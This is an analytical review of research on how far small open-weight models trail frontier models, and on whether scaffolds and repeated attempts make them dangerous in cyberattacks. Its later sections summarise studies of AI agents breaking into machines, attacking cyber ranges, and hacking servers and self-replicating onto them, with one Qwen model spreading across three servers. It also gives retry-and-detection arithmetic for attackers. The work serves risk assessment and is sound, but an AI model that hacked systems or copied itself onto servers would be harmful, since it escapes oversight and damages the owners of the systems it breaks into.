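The best-known estimate of how far small models lag behind the frontier comes from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2025, it calculated that models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

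The estimate is based on two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), an index of mostly short tests, and LMArena, where people vote for the chat reply they prefer. None of these tests whether a model can finish a long task. Epoch AI warned that the real-world lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

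A later dataset from Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The lag therefore still falls within the 6-to-12-month range, but this is very uncertain because the Qwen model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151. The index also measures general capability, so it doesn't isolate performance on long tasks.

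Public tests probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open models of any size were about 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it. Developers of open models may train on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to filter the tests out of their training data. Some open models may also have scored lower on private tests because outside companies hosted them incorrectly. If small models are tuned to public benchmarks at least as closely as these open models, they could be more than a year behind on unfamiliar work.

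On agentic benchmarks, small models lag by a similar number of months, but the gap in ability is much larger. *Terminal-World* (2026) introduced Terminal-World-32B in May 2026, with a score of 31.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5, released nine months earlier, started at 31.3% in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But frontier models improved quickly in the meantime. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) report scores of 87.4% for the best systems on version 2.1 of the test and 28.8% for the strongest models below 10 billion parameters. A small model can thus be only about a year behind and still fail most of the tasks that frontier models complete.

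Very large open models are far ahead of small ones too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists eight models with 501 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which score between 56.4% and 90.6% on version 2.1. The highest-scoring model has 748 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion at a time, so it does less computation per word than a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. However, it needs far more memory than a consumer graphics card provides.

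### The missing time horizons

Time horizons would be a natural way to track progress on long tasks, but METR's figures for open models are old and mostly concern large ones. In June 2025, METR published these 50% horizons, measured on its earlier task suite:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 minutes |
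| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes |

Qwen2.5-72B was about level with the original GPT-4, then 18 months old. METR judged the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 to be similar to frontier models of late 2024. The margins of error are wide, from 13 to 64 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528. METR also spent only about a working day adapting its scaffold to each model, and noted that the models might perform much better with another scaffold. Later in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking reached just under an hour, roughly matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier.

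No current small model appears to have a METR time horizon. The only model in the 2025 data known to fit easily on a consumer graphics card is GPT-2, from 2019, with a horizon of about two seconds. Liu and Han's repairs allow a rough estimate for newer models. Their two Qwen models passed most of the ordinary tasks but fewer than half of those expected to take a person an hour or more, so the task length at which they succeed half the time may be near an hour for this familiar kind of work. METR's tasks are more varied, and a horizon measured on them could be much shorter.

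### Finding a solution and recognising it

Repeated attempts narrow the gap between small and large models on long tasks, as they do in mathematics. Suvarna and colleagues tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and an easier set called TBLite, with 32 attempts at each task. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B (a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work) and the very large GLM-5.2. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 led Tmax-9B by 17.7 points with one attempt, and by 8 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved on a single attempt.

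To test how well models choose among attempts, the team had each model read 32 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and pick the one most likely to have succeeded. The table shows how often the chosen run had solved the task.

| Who chooses | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

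Qwen3.5-9B scored 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when it chose among its own runs, with no change to its weights and no outside help. This is good evidence that inference-time amplification works for a small model on multi-step tasks. But the method removed only 18% of the failures, compared with roughly half to two-thirds in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which used separately trained scorers. Even if Qwen3.5-9B had always chosen its best run, it would have scored below GLM-5.2's single-attempt 62.3%.

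The models judged each run from its text alone. Suvarna and colleagues suggest trying a verifier that writes and runs its own tests, which might do better.

Small models were also poor at predicting whether they would succeed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 41 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 24 and GLM-5.2 by 15. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. A scaffold that used these predictions to decide when to call a larger model would often fail to call it when needed.

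Small and large models failed in much the same ways. Both repeated steps, ignored parts of the instructions and checked their work too little, but the small models did so more often. This fits the roughly constant disadvantage per step in Liu and Han's data better than it fits a weakness found only in small models.

Extra compute may help very small models less. In *SWE-TRACE*, a method that guides and selects steps during a run raised the SWE-bench Verified score of a trained 30-billion-parameter model (about 3 billion active) from 63.5% to 71.2%. It raised the score of a trained 4-billion-parameter model from 38.9% to 40.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

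Training Qwen3.5-9B for terminal work mostly made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve with repeated attempts. On TBLite, the trained model, Tmax-9B, succeeded on 55.1% of single attempts, compared with 42.0% for the original model. With 32 attempts, the two solved nearly the same share of tasks, 84% and 85%. On the harder set, training also raised the share of tasks solved at least once, from 56.2% to 61.8%.

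### Small models trained for one job

Developers can go further by training a small model for one part of a long task. In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run the commands that a coding agent needs to build and test software. These commands can print tens of thousands of tokens, which fill the agent's context. In their system, a frontier model hands the job to the small model, which runs the commands and returns a short summary.

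The team tested Terminus-4B in a supporting role, with GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the main agent. They compared it with Claude models in the same role, the untrained Qwen3-4B, and a version that had completed only the first stage of training. Terminus-4B cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% without lowering its success on SWE-bench Pro, and it often did the supporting job better than the frontier models.

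In one example from *Terminus-4B*, the main agent used 2.46 million tokens when it ran the commands itself and 740,000 when it delegated them to a small model. The small model ran nine commands and reported that one test had failed because a stored snapshot was out of date.

This supports Belcak and colleagues' case for mixed systems, but provides little evidence about small models working alone. Terminus-4B has one tool and a default limit of ten turns, and a frontier model still plans the repair and edits the code. Frontier models also supplied the examples Terminus-4B was trained on and graded its practice runs.

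In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on a longer task, in which the model has up to 40 turns to search for the documents needed to answer a question. The scaffold stores everything the model finds, removes duplicates, tracks names and dates that link documents, and records which claims the model has checked. The model decides what to search for, which documents to keep on a list of at most 30, what to verify and when to stop.

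The next table averages the results over eight sets of questions.

| Model | Relevant documents seen | Relevant documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 59% | 26% |
| Harness-1 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 76% |

The untrained model found most of the relevant documents but kept fewer than half of the relevant ones it found. As with the terminal tasks, it was better at finding the right material than at recognising it. Harness-1 largely overcame this weakness and also did well on four sets of questions not used in its training.

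The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the small model, because the frontier models ran in an older scaffold. Jiang and colleagues found that their new scaffold added about 4 points with the same model. A similar gain would take GPT-5.4 to about 75%, slightly ahead of Harness-1. The task also only requires a list of documents, and a separate model has to write the answer.

Most of Harness-1's improvement seems to come from its trained weights. On BrowseComp+, a set of hard search questions, the untrained model kept 10.9% of the relevant documents and the full system kept 58.4%. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the scaffold's special features on a sample of 100 questions, the trained model still kept 51.3%, preserving about 85% of the gain. But the scaffold also shaped what the model learned, since GPT-5.4 produced 899 example searches inside it and the small model then practised there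 on thousands of questions about company filings. Separating the effects of training and scaffold more cleanly would also require testing the untrained model in the full scaffold.

Because training changed their weights, neither Harness-1 nor Terminus-4B shows how much a scaffold alone can add to a small model.

### Skills tied to one scaffold

Training inside a scaffold can also leave a model dependent on it. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared four models of 30 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for software repair, with the general models they came from. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified.

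| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, not tuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, not tuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius-30B, which was trained on runs in OpenHands, lost 29 points when it moved to mini-SWE-agent. Nex-N1 lost 35 points on the same move, even though its training had included several formats. SWE-Lego did worst of all in OpenCode, which could not parse its tool-call format. A developer could probably fix this in the scaffold without retraining the model.

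Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because the untuned models vary by fewer points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the untuned Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score when run in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than the 59% lost by the tuned Nebius-30B. Outside OpenHands, the tuned models still beat their untuned versions in 11 of 12 comparisons. Much of what they learned therefore carried over to other scaffolds, though a score from one favourable scaffold exaggerates how much.

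The team suspects that models learn a scaffold's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. To test the value of plans, it ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in Claude Code with plans from different sources. The model resolved 42.8% of the bugs without a separate plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns, so some of the gain may come from what it found there. Still, the 9.6-point gap between Sonnet's plans and the small model's own is strong evidence that weak investigation and planning limit small models' ability to fix bugs.

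Thangarajah and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small model on 576 successful runs with plans that the very large GLM-4.7 had produced in Claude Code. Without a separate plan, the small model's score rose by 10 points in Claude Code, but by only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

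## Does the limit hold in computer hacking?

Hacking includes both the short, checkable problems and the long multi-step tasks that sceptics distinguish. Finding a flaw in a piece of code is short, and an attack that exploits it can usually be checked by whether it gives access. Taking over a company's network is long, because the attacker has to find a way in, gain more control and move from machine to machine, with each step depending on earlier ones. If the sceptics are right, extra compute and better scaffolds should help small models much more with the short problems than with taking over a network.

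Few researchers have tested this on small models. In *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath (2026) cites a survey of research on attacks by language models. Only about a quarter of the papers in that survey evaluated local or small models.

### Puzzles that confirm their own answers

A capture-the-flag challenge hides a secret string in a program, file or website, and the solver proves success by submitting it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used such challenges to measure how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 32 billion parameters. The main test had 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students.

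With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the tasks. Eight hours of computation on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, raised this to above 81% and cost less than $36. That removed over half of the failures, about the same share as in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. As in mathematics, most of the gain depended on a verifier, which here is the flag.

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend the budget. The agent could make more attempts, make longer ones, rewrite its own instructions after a failure, redesign its own scaffold, or train on its own successes. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Longer attempts helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. Training on just 33 successful runs improved the model too, though that isn't inference-time amplification. More attempts and longer ones also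 raised scores on two other sets of challenges, including 200 from a university competition.

The largest gains require a target that the attacker can reset or copy. An attacker can study a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore counted only the first attempt on targets that the attacker could not reset or copy. The attacker can still prepare by improving the agent on practice problems, but that takes more computation, and the same amount of computation produced a smaller gain.

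### Recognising a published flaw

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to it. Within days, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that much cheaper models could recognise some of the same flaws. Stanislav Fort, who wrote it, founded AISLE, a company whose system finds and repairs software flaws using models from several developers. AISLE therefore has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

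Fort gave eight models the function that contained Mythos's best-known find, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and some context about how the function was used. All eight reported the flaw. Three of them were small: gpt-oss-20b (20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion active), Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B.

The results were very different for a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained it, and that model is too large to count as small because it has 120 billion parameters in total, although only 5.1 billion are active. None of the three small models explained the flaw, and Qwen3-32B described the code as robust.

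Critics objected that Fort had already done the searching by picking out the right function, and that his prompts contained hints. The OpenBSD prompt, for example, drew attention to the kind of arithmetic that caused the flaw. They also objected that a model may report a flaw whether or not one exists. After a reader raised this point, Fort tested the repaired FreeBSD function, and gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in all three runs. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, did the same.

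False alarms matter a lot because serious flaws are rare. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags 10% of sound functions. For each real flaw it would raise about a hundred false alarms, so only about 1% of its reports would be correct.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a less guided test. Five models, none known to be small, received either the whole file or only the faulty function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw. With the whole file, no run gave a fully correct account of either flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time it received the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components in all eight runs when it received only the faulty function. Narrowing the search therefore made a large difference, even for a frontier model.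 Semgrep sells code-scanning software, so it also has an interest in showing that models need help finding where to look.

The failures on whole files don't set a firm limit on those models either, because their performance evidently varies a lot with the setup and with how strict the scoring is. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced both flaws and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD one.

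### Scanning everything

AISLE replied by automating the search. Fort describes a scanner in *System Over Model* that examines every file in a codebase separately. One call to a model summarises what the file does, and a second looks for flaws. Further calls try to rule out each suspected flaw, using text searches of the rest of the code. The scanner has no agent loop and doesn't run any code.

The table combines both of Fort's experiments on the FreeBSD flaw. Each entry is the number of correct results in three runs. For the repaired code, a correct result means not reporting the flaw.

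| Model | Function alone, flawed | Function alone, repaired | Whole file with scanner, flawed | Whole file with scanner, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (3.6B active) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b (5.1B active) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scaffold stopped gpt-oss-20b from reporting the repaired flaw, though the model missed the real one once. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with the scanner, but named the right function in only two of eight runs in Semgrep's whole-file test. These samples are very small, the two companies scored answers differently, and Fort had tuned the scanner's prompts for this general class of flaw. Still, the results suggest that a simple scaffold can replace much of the guidance in his first test.

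Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap commercial model of undisclosed size, to scan the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. The experiments cost less than $100 in total. The scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system.

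This shows that cheap models can help find new flaws in a very large codebase, but by METR's test the scan is 35,000 short tasks rather than one long one. Models known to be small were used only in tests on files with known flaws, and the final review relied on other tools. Exploiting a flaw is also a different task from finding one. In his first article, Fort asked models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody tested whether those ideas would work.

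### Very large open models on long attacks

The best measurements of long attacks come from AISI, but they are of very large open models, so they apply to small ones only by analogy. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first kind of test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, ranging in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. The second kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.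 It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

Sceptics would expect a longer lag on the longer test. But AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

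*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds results for a newer model on the same range. CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI. The table shows average results with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

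Kimi K3's average includes one run that completed all 32 steps; the other nine averaged about 15. If each run had an independent 10% chance of finishing, 22 runs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and repeated runs require a network that resets each time. The test network also has a route deliberately built into it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

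Task length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. UK AISI and CAISI also gave models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far each model got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the program runs, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. An exploit can take many steps to build, but this test doesn't involve a network or require the model to find the flaw. A model that lacks the skill to build exploits could stall on a cyber range however well it plans.

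Newer estimates put the overall lag at a similar level. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, another very large model, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Frontier models have meanwhile solved a harder range than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, both models solved this range in every completed run, although it has stronger defences and no planted route.

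### One link in the chain

Researchers have tested small models more on single stages of an attack. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full control of it. They gave the agent up to 40 rounds on each of 12 test machines, each with one planted weakness.

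Their scaffold had the model reason before acting, analyse the latest output, consult reference material and follow a checklist of places to look, and it shortened the history. In some runs, the model received a one-line hint about which part of the system to examine. The table shows the share of machines on which the agent succeeded at least once in three runs.

| Model | No help | Hints only | Scaffold only | Both |
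|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not small) | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 42% | 67% | – | – |

The scaffold helped each small model break into one more machine without hints, and six or seven more with them. With a hint and a good scaffold, the models could often exploit a weakness, but they seldom found one unaided. Probst and colleagues conclude that finding weaknesses is the main bottleneck. They suggest that ordinary scanning software could supply similar hints, so that the scaffold would do much of the discovery, but they did not test this.

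The match between the small models and GPT-4o at 67% should be interpreted cautiously, because GPT-4o had hints but not the new scaffold. Without hints, the scaffold also helped the cheap commercial model more than the small ones. These differences come from only 12 machines, so one machine changes a score by about 8 points. Results also varied between runs. In the best setup found for Llama 3.1 8B, the model took over eight machines, but it succeeded on three of them in only one of three runs.

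With hints available, the most useful single addition was having the model analyse each output before choosing the next command. This step alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from two machines to six. Small models had often ignored useful information already on the screen, and the analysis made them more likely to use it. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones trained to reason may need the step less.

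Two other experiments let small models attack a whole machine, though the machine had many planted weaknesses and no defences. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested a local model with 8 billion parameters. The scaffold ranked the likely weaknesses and blocked many faulty commands before they ran. The model gained full control through some of the weaknesses, but completed only 10.9% of a checklist that counted each weakness as a separate task. It invented commands, misread output and often failed to recover from mistakes.

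An attacker needs only one way in, so the 10.9% score isn't the chance of a successful break-in. It does show that the model was unreliable across the list, and You and colleagues describe the agent as not yet operationally reliable.

A somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, had trouble mainly with stopping early. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by four models against one target with several weaknesses. Qwen declared the attack finished too soon in 52 runs, usually after exploiting one or two weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite, a commercial model of undisclosed size, exploited every weakness in 85% of its runs. A scaffold that checked progress against a list might prevent some of Qwen's early stops, as Mingbird's completion checks did in office work, but Qwen might still fail to exploit the remaining weaknesses.

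### Why long attacks stall

AISI couldn't tell from its agents' progress whether they lacked skill or planned poorly. Transcripts are more informative, and *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) examines those of two agents that attacked three practice machines. One agent used Kimi K2.5, a very large open model, in an older scaffold where a person ran the commands the model chose. The other used Claude Opus 4.8 in a newer, fully automatic scaffold.

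Opus solved all three machines in every run that counted. Kimi solved the easiest machine in all five runs but neither of the others. In its three runs on the harder machines, it completed 7, 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. All three machines have published solutions that either model may have seen in training.

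Lovelace and colleagues suspected that agents fail on long attacks because they lose track of earlier findings, so they added a written memory to both scaffolds. The memory did not improve the results. The team tried it with Kimi only on the easiest machine, where it nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle. These tests provide little evidence about memory on longer attacks, because Opus never repeated a search it had already done, and the memory had no lost findings to restore.

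Kimi's three failures looked more like failures of planning. In each one, the agent found information that pointed to a way forward but didn't use it, and kept trying variations of a tactic that had already failed. One of the runs also showed clear signs of forgetting.

Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, showed a related weakness on a longer target. In three exploratory runs, it used up its limit of 60 decisions without breaking in. It spent nearly all of them examining and testing the system in ever finer detail, and in two of the runs it never selected a task to exploit what it had found. Six failed runs by two large models can't establish a general cause. But Probst and colleagues' small models also overlooked useful findings, so models of very different sizes may share the problem.

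### From break-in to finished task

The most direct evidence on whether small models can complete a whole chain of hacking steps comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a server and then install a working copy of a language model on it. Installing the copy is ordinary technical work, but the agent has to break in first.

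The table excludes runs where the model refused. Its last column, calculated from the number of runs, shows how often agents that took control of the server went on to finish.

| Model | Took control | Finished whole task | Finished after taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (3B active) | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (3B active) | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 57% |
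| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (not small) | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 83% |

Every model except Opus 4.6, which usually finished, did much better on the break-in than on the whole task. This is the pattern sceptics describe, but model size explains only part of it. Qwen3.6-27B finished more often than both a model with more than four times as many parameters and the frontier model from six months earlier. It also matched GPT-5.4, a commercial model from March 2026, which finished in 33% of its runs.

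The comparison with commercial models favours the small Qwen models in two ways. The commercial models had to install the 122-billion-parameter model, while each Qwen model installed a copy of itself, so the small ones had less to install. The Qwen agents also handed the second half of the job to a fresh agent so that the history of the break-in didn't fill its context, while the commercial models did everything in one session.

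The targets were easy. Each had a single weakness and no defences, stored the login details an attacker needed, and was named in the instructions. Air and colleagues ran the small models on one data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, though they argue that models of this size fit on high-end consumer hardware.

They also report one longer chain, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread through three servers in succession in under three hours without human help, with each copy attacking the next server. If every stage had an independent one-in-three chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would get that far. The demonstration shows that a small model can complete such a chain, but not how often.

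In the same table, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor have the same number of parameters and ran in the same scaffold. The successor took control in 81% of runs, up from 36%, and finished the task in 13%, up from none. Both gains must therefore come mainly from training.

No comparable test measures whether a better scaffold helps small models complete whole attacks. Wei and colleagues improved scores on separate puzzles, Fort reduced false alarms about single files, and Probst and colleagues improved one stage of an attack. AISI found that agents can complete longer hacking tasks with larger token budgets, but that finding concerns frontier models. In Palisade's experiment, splitting the work between two agents may well have raised the small models' completion rates, since Air and colleagues attribute many of the later failures to full context windows and slow file transfers. But they never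 ran the small models without the split, so its effect is unknown.

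## Does weakness on long tasks limit the added danger?

Researchers have not measured how much a better scaffold helps a small model carry out a whole attack, so the case for limited danger rests partly on reasoning. The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

1. Inference-time amplification helps small models mainly on short, checkable problems.
2. Serious harm usually requires a long chain of dependent actions.
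3. Amplification therefore adds little serious danger.

Gains on short problems can matter in a long chain. If a scaffold raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 95% on each of 20 steps, and the model never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing the chain rises from 12% to 36%. So the argument also depends on attackers being unable to apply amplification to each step separately.

### When failure is slow or visible

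Weakness on long tasks most plausibly limits the added danger where failed attempts are hard to repeat. Amplification mostly works by letting a model make many quick attempts and keeping one that succeeds. In physical work, each failure can take days and use up materials, and it may not reveal what went wrong.

In biology, reading, planning and designing happen on a computer, where a model can answer in seconds, but laboratory work can't be sped up in the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says that software can propose new proteins quickly, but many don't work as intended, and only laboratory tests show which ones do. The report adds that, according to some experts, novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

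Even the computer stages often lack a verifier, because a novice can't tell good laboratory advice from bad. Voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, doesn't necessarily help either. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Voting did not improve the score on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge.

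Failed attempts can also alert the target. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access and put the defenders on guard, and a clumsy fraudster may prompt the victim to call the bank. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger if it is based on the difficulty of retrying instead of the length of the task. Where harm would be worst, retries are often slow, expensive or conspicuous, so small models lose the main source of their gains.

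Bengio and colleagues also support the sceptics on hacking. They wrote in February 2026 that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks, because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Frontier models have since completed long simulated attacks, but many of the small models researchers have tested still fail in these ways.

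### Harms that need one short success

Some harms don't require a long chain of steps. A model can write a fraudulent message in one call, a reply shows that it worked, and the sender can try thousands of people. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has very likely contributed to the rise in deepfakes and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and other information). They consider its contribution to the theft of data and passwords limited and probably secondary to other causes. So AI's effect so far is clearest in harms where the model has only a short task.

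Sceptics can answer that a model which already writes a convincing message gains little from writing fifty and picking the best. Larger frauds also have long stages that are hard to check, such as keeping up a deception for weeks.

Weakness on long tasks limits the added danger less for software flaws, because finding one can be a short task, extra compute helps, and the finder can pass the flaw to someone who knows how to use it. But short tasks can still be hard. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school hacking competition and then solved nothing in a professional one. Both competitions used short puzzles that let solvers confirm their answers.

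### People who supply the plan

The argument also assumes that the model works alone. But according to Bengio and colleagues, people usually set the strategy, divide the operation into manageable subtasks and step in when the model makes a mistake. These people supply the abilities that small models most often lack.

In November 2025, an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, leaving people only the critical decisions. If effort means working time, and supervision takes no extra time, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. The attacker used the company's own models, so the case doesn't show that a small model could do as much of the work.

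A sceptic would reply that the model only speeds up people who can already plan a serious attack, and that such people are scarce and already dangerous. This does limit the added danger, though more attacks by the same people would still mean more harm. It limits the danger less when the model needs only simple guidance. In Probst and colleagues' experiment, a one-line hint and a better scaffold let small models take over most of the practice machines.

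### Trying a long chain many times

Suppose a model completes a chain only 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^k$, which exceeds 50% at 69 attempts and 90% at 230. An attacker who needs only one success might therefore accept a very unreliable model.

Attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated in July 2026 that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 runs would give an even chance of at least one success and cost about $3,200 with GLM-5.2 or $82 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models are very large, and their actual chance of success per run may be lower. But the cost alone wouldn't stop a criminal group, since ransomware attackers take more than a billion dollars a year from victims, according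 to an estimate that Wei and colleagues cite.

Detection can matter much more than cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of eventual success is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p=1\%$, this gives about 50% if one failure in a hundred leads to detection, 17% if one in twenty does and 5% if one in five does. However, these figures apply to a single target. An attacker who doesn't care which company they attack can move on to the next one, unless defenders share what they have learned.

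Attempts may also fail for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with a modified coverage formula:

$$\text{coverage}=1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, attempts are independent. With a lower $\alpha$, each new attempt adds less to the chance of success. At $p=1\%$, reaching a 50% chance of success takes about 420 attempts with $\alpha=0.7$ and about 4,800 with $\alpha=0.5$.

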